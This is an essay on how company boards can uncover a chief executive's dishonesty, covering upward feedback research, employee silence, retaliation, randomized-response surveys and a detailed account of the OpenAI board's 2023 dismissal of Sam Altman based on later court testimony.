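Companies often run these reviews in the hope that feedback will help managers improve. A much-cited 2005 meta-analysis by Smither, London and Reilly pooled earlier studies of whether managers improve after such feedback. Baldwin (2012) later followed 5,128 people through four rounds of feedback over three years and found substantially weaker gains than the meta-analysis had. Novices and people who started with low scores improved fastest. Part of the improvement among low scorers may be due to chance, since somebody who has an unusually bad year will tend to do better the next year with or without feedback. Few chief executives are novices, so a board probably shouldn't expect much improvement.

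A chief executive's marks can rise because he has replaced the people who rated him poorly. If he replaces the heads of product and safety with two people who give him 5, his average for candour could rise from 4.0 to 5.0 without any change in his conduct. Directors who compare one year's review with the last should check who has left in between.

Anonymity may also make the feedback less effective. According to *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations*, managers changed their behaviour less in response to criticism that employees had volunteered anonymously than to signed criticism. The difference shrank when all employees had to give feedback. If a board requires every direct report to answer, it also prevents the chief executive from learning anything from who chose to reply.

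None of this research tests whether the two low marks are deserved, which matters more than improvement to a board that doubts the chief executive's honesty.

### Habits and secrets

Directors are most likely to learn something from a review when the chief executive has a habit that many people see. A chief executive who gives each manager a slightly different story may get away with it for years, because each manager notices one odd incident and puts it down to a misunderstanding. An interviewer who talks to six of these managers in the same week can put the incidents together. If all six have seen the habit and each has an independent 40% chance of mentioning it, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will and a 77% chance that at least two will.

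A review is much less likely to uncover a secret that only one or two people know. Suppose the chief executive has approved a payment to a relative's firm and only the head of finance knows. The head of finance may have signed the payment too, and would be the obvious source if the board found out, so the chance of a mention might be 10%. A low mark wouldn't help much. If the head of finance gives the chief executive 1 for integrity and the other five reviewers give 5, the average is 4.3, which looks fine. An interviewer can end with "What should the board know that I haven't asked about?", but an internal auditor with access to the payment records is more likely to uncover the payment.

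At WorldCom, a review of Bernard Ebbers might well have produced complaints that he neglected customers and lacked a strategy. It would have been much less likely to uncover the false entries, because most of the people who knew about them worked in Scott Sullivan's finance department, and the interviewers would have spent most of their time with other people.

A review with no complaints should therefore reassure directors much more about habits than about secrets. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads colleagues. As before, each of the six would mention it 40% of the time if it were true and would complain 10% of the time if it weren't. If nobody complains, the chance falls to about 2%. But if directors start with a 20% chance that there is a secret payment, and the head of finance says nothing, the chance falls only to about 18%, because the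 head of finance would probably say nothing even if there were one.

The 2% is too low if the managers don't decide independently whether to speak. If the chief executive sacked a critic last year, all six may keep quiet for the same reason, and the board would learn very little from asking them.

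## Why employees stay silent, and how a board can protect them

A board can invite every employee to speak to its directors and still hear from nobody. Employees who know something damaging about the chief executive will first consider what will happen to them if they report it. Directors can't easily tell whether staff are silent because they are afraid or because they are content.

### What people don't tell their bosses

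Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time business classes at a large city university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. About half felt generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% didn't feel comfortable at all.

They most often avoided talking about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Ethics and fairness came up in 20% of the interviews. A board with doubts about its chief executive wants to hear about both subjects.

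Many interviewees gave more than one reason for keeping quiet.

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about hurting somebody else | 20% |

A promise that nobody will lose their job for speaking up addresses only the fear of punishment. Being labeled a "troublemaker" can do as much damage more slowly, even if the boss never does anything that a rule could forbid. Milliken and colleagues describe how coworkers trust the employee less and stop cooperating, which makes the work harder to do well, and the employee is eventually passed over for promotion.

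Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. This is another reason not to take a whole team's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The sample was small and fairly young, and the interviewees described their own behaviour from memory. Senior executives have more standing than junior analysts, which may make them bolder, but they also have more to lose.

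Employees also watch leaders well above their own boss. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) drew on 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research units of a high-tech multinational. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, also titled *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, the researchers chose the units in matched pairs, one high and one low on a company survey about speaking up. When interviewees explained why they considered speaking up risky or futile, they cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. The engineer at the pump company is three levels below the chief executive and has met him twice, but the chief executive's reputation may still keep the engineer quiet.

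The usual advice for getting people to speak up is aimed at managers. An overview by SIOP, an American society of workplace psychologists, describes leadership as perhaps one of the best-supported influences on whether people speak up, and recommends building trust and asking for ideas. This doesn't help a board when the leader is the problem. Directors can do more about employees' sense that speaking up is futile. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence in a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. A director who privately tells an employee what the board did with their report gives them some reason to come back.

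### What a chief executive can take away

A senior employee who criticises the chief executive to the board puts several things at risk:

- **Job.** The chief executive can usually dismiss a direct report, or reorganise the company so that the post no longer exists.
- **Promotion.** He decides who runs the larger division and has a strong say in whom the board considers as his successor.
- **Shares.** Companies often pay senior staff partly in shares that become theirs only after several more years of work. Someone who leaves early usually loses the rest.
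- **Reputation.** Future employers will ask him what the person was like to work with, and a pause on the telephone can do a lot of damage.

Suppose the pump company's head of product has $1.5 million in shares that she hasn't yet earned. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the chief executive will find out she spoke, and a 70% chance that he will keep his job whether or not he finds out. If he finds out and stays, he will dismiss her and she will lose the shares. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 0.7 × $1.5 million, or $525,000, not counting her salary or reputation. In return, she gets a clearer conscience and part of any benefit to the company.

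The board can reduce an employee's expected loss from speaking up by making the chief executive less likely to find out, or by being more willing to remove him if what she says is true. But the more readily the board acts on what she says, the harder it is to hide that she spoke.

### How acting on a report exposes its source

A board's questions can reveal which employee spoke to a director, even if the chief executive never sees any notes of the conversation. Suppose the head of safety tells a director that he never agreed to skip the second cold test. The board, which has never taken an interest in cold tests, then asks the chief executive for the records of this one. The chief executive knows that very few people could have prompted the request, and that he recently misquoted one of them.

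If the directors protect the head of safety by doing nothing, he will have taken a risk for no result, and the next person who hears about it will conclude that telling the board anything is pointless.

The directors could instead act and refuse to explain. This may work for a small step, such as asking for another test. It works badly for a dismissal, because the chief executive can't answer a charge he hasn't heard, and staff and investors may suspect that the board has no good reason. OpenAI's directors had this problem in November 2023, when they said little about their sources. But a board that gives enough detail to convince people will probably identify the head of safety.

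Directors can cite emails instead of a conversation to protect a source, but somebody has to look for the emails, and a search that begins the day after a private meeting can expose the source as easily as a question can.

### Why a board shouldn't react too sharply to one report

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game with three players. A principal wants to stop an agent from misbehaving. A monitor sees what the agent does and can tell the principal, but the principal can't verify the message. The agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. Applied to a board, the principal is the board, the agent is the chief executive and the monitor is a senior employee.

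A board that responds too readily to complaints ends up receiving none. If it intervenes only after an employee complains, every intervention shows the chief executive that the employee talked. The chief executive can therefore threaten the employee: "If they come after me, I'll come after you." As long as the employee believes the threat and stays quiet, the board doesn't intervene and the chief executive never has to carry it out.

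A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a less responsive policy can help. Suppose the head of product would lose 100 if punished and gain 40 from having spoken up. The chief executive will punish her whenever the board opens an inquiry.

| Board's policy | Chance of inquiry if she is silent | Chance of inquiry if she speaks | Extra expected cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire only after a report, and always then | 0% | 100% | 100 |
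| Sometimes inquire without one | 30% | 60% | 30 |

Under the first policy she stays silent, because she would lose 100 by speaking and speaking is worth only 40 to her. Under the second she speaks, because speaking adds only 30 to the loss she already expects. The board now receives her report, although it acts on it only 60% of the time.

The second policy also gives the chief executive more to lose by making the threat. Even if the deputy obeys him, the board will open an inquiry 30% of the time. He must then either punish her anyway or let everyone see that he doesn't carry out his threats.

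A board can adopt part of this policy quite easily by picking a few of the chief executive's statements at random each quarter and checking them against the records. If it checks "safety has approved the launch" one quarter, the chief executive can't tell whether somebody complained or the statement was picked at random. The checks might also turn up statements that the records contradict.

Ignoring some reports is much harder to defend. If a report suggests that pumps may stop in the cold, the board has to look into it at once, even if that puts the source at risk. Directors can use chance to decide whether to open an inquiry, but any later decision, including a dismissal, has to be based on evidence.

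Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find a different problem with severe responses. In their model, a boss may abuse several subordinates, each of whom decides whether to report it. When the punishment for conviction far outweighs what he gains from the abuse, abusing one subordinate makes him less inclined to abuse another. A victim therefore has reason to think that her colleagues have nothing to report. Because she wants to report only if others will, her decision depends on her guesses about them as well as on what happened to her. Reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment.

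This is a reason for boards to have responses short of dismissal, such as a formal warning or a requirement that the chief executive confirm important agreements in writing. The model fits a careful offender better than someone who misleads colleagues out of habit, because a habitual offender would not stop at one victim.

### Surveys that deliberately add noise

Randomness can also protect people who answer sensitive questions. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed that survey respondents use a private random device, such as a die. In one version, anyone who rolls a 1 or 2 says "yes", and everyone else answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession or the result of the roll, but a researcher who knows the odds can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes".

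But a nervous person who rolls a 1 may say "no" anyway, and if enough people do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. "Hard garbling" avoids this by having the computer add the noise, which records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a fixed proportion of the "no" answers to "yes". *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which hard garbling got more information out of people than direct questions did. Private randomising worked better than the paper's theory predicted, and false accusations slightly but persistently biased the results.

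In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a survey method called hard garbling with workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half, chosen at random, answered directly. The interviewers told the others that the system would record at least one in five responses as "yes", so nobody who said "yes" would be alone. The researchers later dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer hadn't followed the procedure for entering answers.

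After removing the noise, they estimated that many more workers had reported harassment in the protected group.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Reported with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Both groups had received strong promises of confidentiality, but these evidently weren't enough for many of the workers who answered directly. Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor made no clear difference, and neither did friendly conversation beforehand. A board's promise of complete confidentiality may therefore do little by itself to make managers speak more openly.

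Boudreau and colleagues considered whether workers had misunderstood the procedure. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but the increases remained when the researchers counted those workers as having answered "no". They also asked everyone another sensitive question, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, without adding noise to the answers. The two groups gave similar answers, so the protected workers don't seem to have become more willing to complain in general.

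The survey also showed that victims can be isolated. At least one worker reported sexual harassment in an estimated 40% of teams, but only 8% of those teams had a second worker who reported it. A company that acts only when two people complain would have missed most of these cases.

A board can draw only limited conclusions from this, because the researchers couldn't check whether individual reports were true, and their estimates assume that nobody falsely reported harassment. That assumption is fair for a garment worker with little to gain, but less so for a head of finance who wants the top job, since the noise also protects false accusers. Boudreau (2026), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, registered a larger trial, with a planned 5,377 workers, to compare different rates of noise.

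### Twenty-five senior staff

Suppose the pump company asks its 25 most senior staff whether the chief executive has ever told them something important that he knew was untrue. The computer changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% probability, and 11 of the recorded answers are "yes".

The recorded share is 11/25, or 44%. To estimate the true share, the board subtracts the noise rate and divides by the proportion of "no" answers that the computer leaves alone:

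(0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.30

So about 30% of the staff, or seven or eight people, probably meant "yes". The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 12 percentage points if the 25 are a random sample from a larger group:

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 25) / 0.80 ≈ 0.12

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth, so the true share could be from about 6% to 54%. If the 25 are the entire senior staff, the noise is the only source of uncertainty and the standard error falls to about 8 points, which still leaves a range of roughly four to eleven people. With 500 staff and the same true share, the standard error would be about 2 points.

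The board could get a better estimate by having the computer choose exactly five people in advance and record "yes" for them whatever they say. This cuts the standard error to about 5 points. But anyone who knows the number five can work out that at least six of the 11 "yes" answers are real. Boudreau and colleagues used a similar method and acknowledge that it gives workers less protection if the data leak.

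The noise also protects senior staff less than it protected the garment workers. If 30% of the staff really mean "yes" and 44% are recorded as "yes", about 68% of the recorded "yes" answers are genuine. A chief executive who got hold of the list and blamed everybody on it would be right about two times in three. For sexual harassment in the factories, the same calculation gives about 29%. The false positives give people less cover when true ones are common, which is also when a board is most worried.

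Repeating the survey with fresh noise each year makes this worse, because it gradually exposes the critics. Someone who means "yes" four years running will appear as "yes" every time, while someone who always means "no" has a 0.2⁴ chance of that, or about one in 600.

The method is close to useless among the chief executive's six direct reports. Even if nobody has a complaint, there is about a one-in-three chance that the computer will record at least two "yes" answers, which would look much like the result if two people did have complaints.

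Even with a precise estimate, the directors wouldn't know what the chief executive said, when he said it or whom to ask. An interviewer can't follow up a "yes" without finding out whether it was real. The survey may be worth running across several hundred managers to detect whether something is wrong, but directors would then have to talk to people.

### Sending reports to outside lawyers

An employee who doesn't trust the directors to keep a secret may prefer to talk to an outsider. In *Sexual harassment at work*, Corbett, Warner and colleagues (2026) studied what people who had experienced harassment thought would help. One measure they identified was an independent body to receive reports. Milliken and colleagues suggest an ombudsman, somebody outside the normal hierarchy who hears complaints in confidence.

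The independent directors could choose an outside law firm to receive complaints about the chief executive. The lawyers would keep employees' names confidential and tell the board only what it needs to know. Directors then couldn't reveal a name by accident, and nobody could find one in the company's email.

But the lawyers can't hide what the report is about. If they tell the board that the chief executive misquoted the head of safety, he will make his own guess about who reported it when the board raises it. The lawyers' client can also ask them for the names of the employees who spoke to them, and a chief executive who sits on the board may have a claim to see their notes.

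An outsider can also hold a report until somebody else makes one about the same person. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed such an "information escrow" in 2012. It suits an employee who would speak up if she knew she wasn't the only one, as in Pei and Strulovici's model. It should work fairly well when a chief executive misleads most of the people directly under him. It would not help when only the head of finance knows about a payment, because nobody else could make a second report.

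### Interviewing everyone

If two directors interview all 25 senior staff every year, a meeting with them doesn't suggest that someone has raised a concern. An audit committee's regular private sessions offer the same protection. At an hour each, the interviews take 25 hours, which is a lot for a part-time director but reasonable for a board that takes the matter seriously. They should all last about the same time, because a three-hour interview with the head of safety would suggest that he had reported a problem.

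The chief executive can still ask people what they said. Those who praised him will be happy to tell him, so anyone who declines will look like a critic. The board should tell everyone, including him, that nobody may ask about the interviews or discuss them. If he asks anyway, a manager can cite the rule and decline to answer, and the question would be worth reporting.

If directors interview everyone, the chief executive can't identify who raised a concern by looking at who was interviewed. But if the concern is about a promise the chief executive made in a meeting, the chief executive can still narrow the source to the people who were there. Yearly interviews also don't help an employee who learns in March about something that can't wait until November.

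### Requiring the board to approve dismissals

A board can require the chief executive to get its approval before dismissing any direct report. The rule should cover all direct reports, since a special rule for the head of safety would show that the board had something to protect. Requiring approval slows the crudest form of retaliation and gives the directors a chance to interview the person before he or she leaves.

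The chief executive can get around the rule without dismissing anyone. He can cut the head of safety's budget, stop inviting him to meetings and give the interesting work to someone else. After a year of this, the head of safety may resign, or his results may be bad enough to justify dismissing him. The directors would then be judging his performance partly on the word of the person who had damaged it. They could also ask to be told about pay cuts and changes of role, but they can't review every decision about who attends a meeting or gets an assignment.

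Approval also assumes that the directors are on the employee's side. David Edwards reported illegal banking practices to Citicorp's board, and in the textbook account the directors had him fired. A board can find an awkward employee as tiresome as a chief executive does, particularly if the complaint shows that the board missed something.

Some employees might complain just to make themselves harder to dismiss. A director can reduce this problem by asking when the alleged poor performance began and what anyone wrote about it at the time. Criticism that first appears in the employee's file the week after the interview with the board is suspicious, but if it goes back two years, the chief executive may well have good grounds for the dismissal.

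### Banning retaliation

Company policies and many laws, including some recent ones for staff at AI companies, forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing. An employee can cite such a ban, and it may deter a cautious chief executive from retaliating. If the employee is punished anyway, a court may award compensation.

But a ban on retaliation works only if somebody can show why the punishment happened. A chief executive who wants to get rid of the head of product for speaking to directors can truthfully say that her launch was late. She would have to prove that he knew she had spoken and that this was his reason, possibly after two years of litigation without a salary. American law forbids employers to punish people for reporting sexual harassment, but Boudreau and colleagues cite research by Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper showing that employers there still use the threat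 of dismissal to deter reports.

Legal protection also depends on how the law defines wrongdoing. A chief executive who tells the head of product one thing and the head of safety another may not have broken any law, so a statute that protects reports of illegal conduct may not protect an employee who reports this. A company policy can be broader and cover any honest report to a director, but it can't stop colleagues from shunning the employee or a former boss from giving a lukewarm reference.

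## OpenAI in 2023: what directors learned from senior staff, and what followed

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Two of his senior colleagues had privately told directors that he misled people, and one of them had sent a long memo with many screenshots as evidence. The directors had heard criticism of a chief executive that staff usually keep from a board, but four days after dismissing Altman the board agreed to take him back.

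Most of the public evidence about those conversations comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable aims. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard parts of that testimony in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle which witnesses to believe about 2023.

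### Six directors, three of them employees

OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board also controlled a for-profit business. Three of its six directors worked there: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy.

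Several directors had left the board in quick succession. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. After the departures, he and the three outsiders could form a majority of the six-member board, but only if all four voted together.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not a director. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a podcast discussion, Brockman technically reported to her but went around her to Altman, whom he had known for years. Brockman also chaired the board that oversaw Altman, which made Murati's position awkward. An employee with a complaint about a chief executive would normally think of the chair first, but at OpenAI that would have been a poor choice.

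### What the directors found out by other routes

Before any employee gave them a memo, the outside directors already had reasons to doubt what Altman told them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview (Fortune, 2024). She later testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

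Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness in Musk's lawsuit, since she works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner agrees with her on this point.

The directors learned about Altman's role in OpenAI's startup fund after guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether its interests conflicted with those of OpenAI's investors. D'Angelo emailed the board, including Altman, to ask. According to Toner's testimony, reproduced in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. She objected that he had never mentioned this while sitting on the board as a director with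 no financial interest in OpenAI.

According to TBPN Digest, Altman earned no fees or share of the profits from the fund, and some people saw his ownership as a legal formality. If so, the fund is weak evidence of greed, but the directors' complaint was about disclosure. Asking the chief executive about the fund worked once a director had heard enough from someone else to know what to ask.

A third matter concerned the safety board, a separate body that reviewed new models before release. A test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, went ahead in India without that review. McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to disclose this had counted against him.

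Directors also caught one discrepancy by talking to each other. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, since D'Angelo's company sold access to AI models made by OpenAI and its competitors. Toner replied that this didn't meet the test for a conflict that the board had already agreed. Brockman then offered a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director caused confusion inside the company. Toner persuaded Altman to raise that problem with D'Angelo first. She later found that the two had talked, but that Altman had never tried to resolve the confusion and had complained only that D'Angelo's product used models from Anthropic, a competitor.

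Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to take oversight seriously. That is her interpretation, and a chief executive may sincerely think that a director who sells competitors' products should go. A board can make better use of the difference between what Altman agreed to say and what he said than of a guess about his motive, and two directors could establish that difference without involving any employee.

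### Sutskever approaches Toner

According to Toner, the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman's honesty. They had not spoken often that year, and he was not a close ally of hers. When she published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

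Sutskever described what happened next in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He talked to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo about Altman, and one or all of them asked whether he had screenshots. He thought it was probably D'Angelo who asked. He then put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He sent it to the three outside directors. He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman.

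Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. Asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought secrecy was necessary even though he sat on the board and held a large stake in the company, and a more junior employee would have had far more reason to worry.

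His testimony leaves some doubt about how he gathered the evidence. RTÉ reports that he told the court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors. In the deposition, he said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, but had compiled the memo after the directors asked for it. Someone who spends a year collecting evidence against his boss is likely to notice whatever supports his case. That could also happen if he were answering a request, but he would have had less time to select the evidence.

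Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman, and told the lawyers so. He already held this view when directors asked him for screenshots. There was nothing wrong with starting with him, but the directors also needed someone else to look for evidence in Altman's favor.

### Murati's complaints

Murati had put her criticisms to Altman more than a year earlier, in a document dated 30 September 2022. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes it at length. She complained that constant panic caused "chaos and churn", that priorities kept changing, and that the company talked about focus while trying to do everything at once. She asked Altman to bring his concerns directly to her so she wouldn't have to hear them from others.

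Most of this is ordinary management feedback, some of it fairly gentle. She noted that Altman often told her that some person or area was failing while also saying that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She advised him to come to her for information and hold detailed reviews until he understood. A director who read this in 2022 would have learned that the senior team was unhappy, but not that anyone thought the chief executive was lying.

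By autumn 2023 Murati had more serious complaints. She spoke to directors herself and gave Sutskever a great deal of material, including screenshots of messages. Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had significantly advanced the board's own.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, has suggested why Murati might have hesitated. According to TBPN Digest's summary of her account, after Murati raised her problems with Altman, he brought the head of personnel to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she made clear that she did not intend to share her feedback with the board. On this account, Altman did not need a written rule against contact with directors to keep her from going to them.

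By Hagey's account, the meetings returned to normal once Murati had ruled out going to the board, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to repair the relationship. There could still be an innocent explanation for the extra person in the room. Many companies would advise a chief executive in a dispute with a deputy to have someone from personnel present, since a third person can protect both sides.

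The head of personnel, Diane Yoon, could have told directors what Altman asked her to do and why. Sutskever covered these meetings in his memo under the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", but he never spoke to Yoon about them. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders for the book. But the memo and the book may both rely on Murati for this episode, so they may not be independent confirmations.

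### Tracing the memo's claims

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, took Sutskever through the memo and asked how he knew what he had written. He said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had also relied on her word for several of the claims.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati told him about a conversation she had had with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
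| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati told him | Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on a safety review | Murati told him and gave him screenshots | Kwon, whom Sutskever described as general counsel |
| Altman gave Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | He knew what Altman had told him | Jakub, for what Altman told him |

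Sutskever did not check the first three claims with Lightcap, Brockman or Kwon. The Y Combinator story had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors, and Lightcap may have heard it from someone else. It was also damaging because it suggested that Altman had behaved the same way in his last job, so a director who read it might well have given it more weight than the recent events that people at OpenAI had seen.

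When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. This is an easy mistake to make about a trusted colleague. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and he now regards second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. He criticised his method but did not withdraw his accusation, and said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the safety review episode.

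The memo listed people the directors could talk to, including two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anybody had talked to them, and he recalled no discussion of it with the other directors. The memo also named another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness, and to Sutskever's knowledge no director spoke to him. The three outside directors could have made calls without telling Sutskever, but if they didn't, they had a list of possible witnesses and didn't use it.

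Much of the memo came from Murati, so directors who had also heard from her in person would have been wrong to treat it as a second independent source, for the reason given in the earlier calculation about managers who repeat one another. How much this matters varies from page to page. If Murati told Sutskever that Kwon was disturbed by something Altman had said, the directors had only her word for it, but if she gave him a screenshot of a message Altman wrote, they had Altman's own words. The memo included, for example, texts between Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever thought had also come from her.

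Screenshots can omit context, because the person who takes them decides where the conversation starts and stops. Murati may have chosen fairly, and the directors could have checked by asking for the complete exchanges, but doing so through the company's systems might have alerted the people they were investigating.

Eddy was representing OpenAI, with Altman as a fellow defendant, so she asked about the parts that Sutskever hadn't checked. Her questions were still good ones, and a director could have asked Sutskever much the same questions over an hour or two in 2023.

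### What did not depend on Murati

The case against Altman did not depend entirely on the memo. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that each of six incidents a lawyer listed had contributed to the board's decision. Most concerned things that directors had seen themselves or could have checked without Murati.

| Incident | Who knew about it first-hand |
|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | The directors, who were discussing candidates with him |
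| He said the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 | The safety board, which knew what it had approved |
| He did not disclose that the test in India had gone ahead without review | The directors, for what he had told them, and the safety board, for whether it had reviewed the test |
| He did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | The directors |
| He misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board | McCauley, for what she had said, and whoever heard Altman |
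| He misrepresented the legal department's view on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model | Murati, for what Altman told her, and Kwon, for the legal department's view |

The incidents are not equally serious. The first may have been a disagreement about what the board needed. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed candidates with more commercial experience, a reasonable preference for a chief executive. Two others were failures to tell the board something. The remaining three were alleged false statements. These matter most, because a board can require more frequent reports from a chief executive who forgets to tell it things, but those reports are of little use if the board doesn't believe them.

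*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of Hagey's reporting, says that Altman made the statement about the safety board to the directors themselves in winter 2022. They therefore knew what he had said and only needed to compare it with the approvals. The claim about McCauley was similarly easy to check, because she knew whether she had said that Toner should go.

The directors depended on Murati more for the GPT-4 Turbo incident than for any other, and she has since repeated her account under oath. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go to the safety board. She had checked with Kwon, so she is a first-hand witness to both conversations, although Kwon's own account would be better evidence of what he thought.

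Sutskever could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Musk's side argued at the trial that Altman had released it without one. Murati could be right about what Altman told her whether or not the model was reviewed. The directors needed to consider separately whether the model had skipped review, which would be a safety problem, and whether Altman had misquoted a lawyer, which would be a reason to trust him less.

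### Lying, or telling people what they want to hear?

Several witnesses in different positions described the same habit. The Standard reports that Murati was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub conflicting things. Toner described the phone call about D'Angelo. These accounts concern separate events, so they support one another better than three versions of the GPT-4 Turbo story would.

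The witnesses have different interests. Murati now runs her own AI company. Sutskever has one too, but at the time of the trial he also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His account of Altman should carry some extra weight because he largely stood by it despite having good reasons to soften it.

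However, even good evidence that Altman habitually contradicted himself doesn't show why he did it. Murati also testified that he put off decisions, avoided controversial ones and told people what they wanted to hear. A manipulative person could behave this way, but so could someone who hates disappointing people. Her 2022 document shows him admitting to her that he might be wrong. Eddy pressed Sutskever on whether he had perceived the conflicting statements as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and Sutskever didn't answer.

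A board might want to dismiss a chief executive in either case, since directors can't oversee a company if what they are told depends on what they want to hear. But dishonesty is a much more serious charge. Altman was entitled to answer it, and the directors didn't give him the chance. He might have had emails showing that he had changed his mind between two conversations, or that Kwon had been less clear than Murati thought.

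### The decision unravels

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. The next day they announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them.

One reason for this was Murati. Reece (2025), a blogger, quotes a passage in which Hagey writes that the directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from her. They were also counting on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent successor. The dilemma of source protection was unusually bad in this case because the directors had put their source in charge.

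The board had said little, and other people offered their own accounts. Field describes a rush of conspiracy theories online. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". An employee who heard this on Friday night had only one sentence from the board, about candour, to compare it with. The outside directors were probably also strangers to much of the staff. Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and he didn't think Toner came in person to every meeting.

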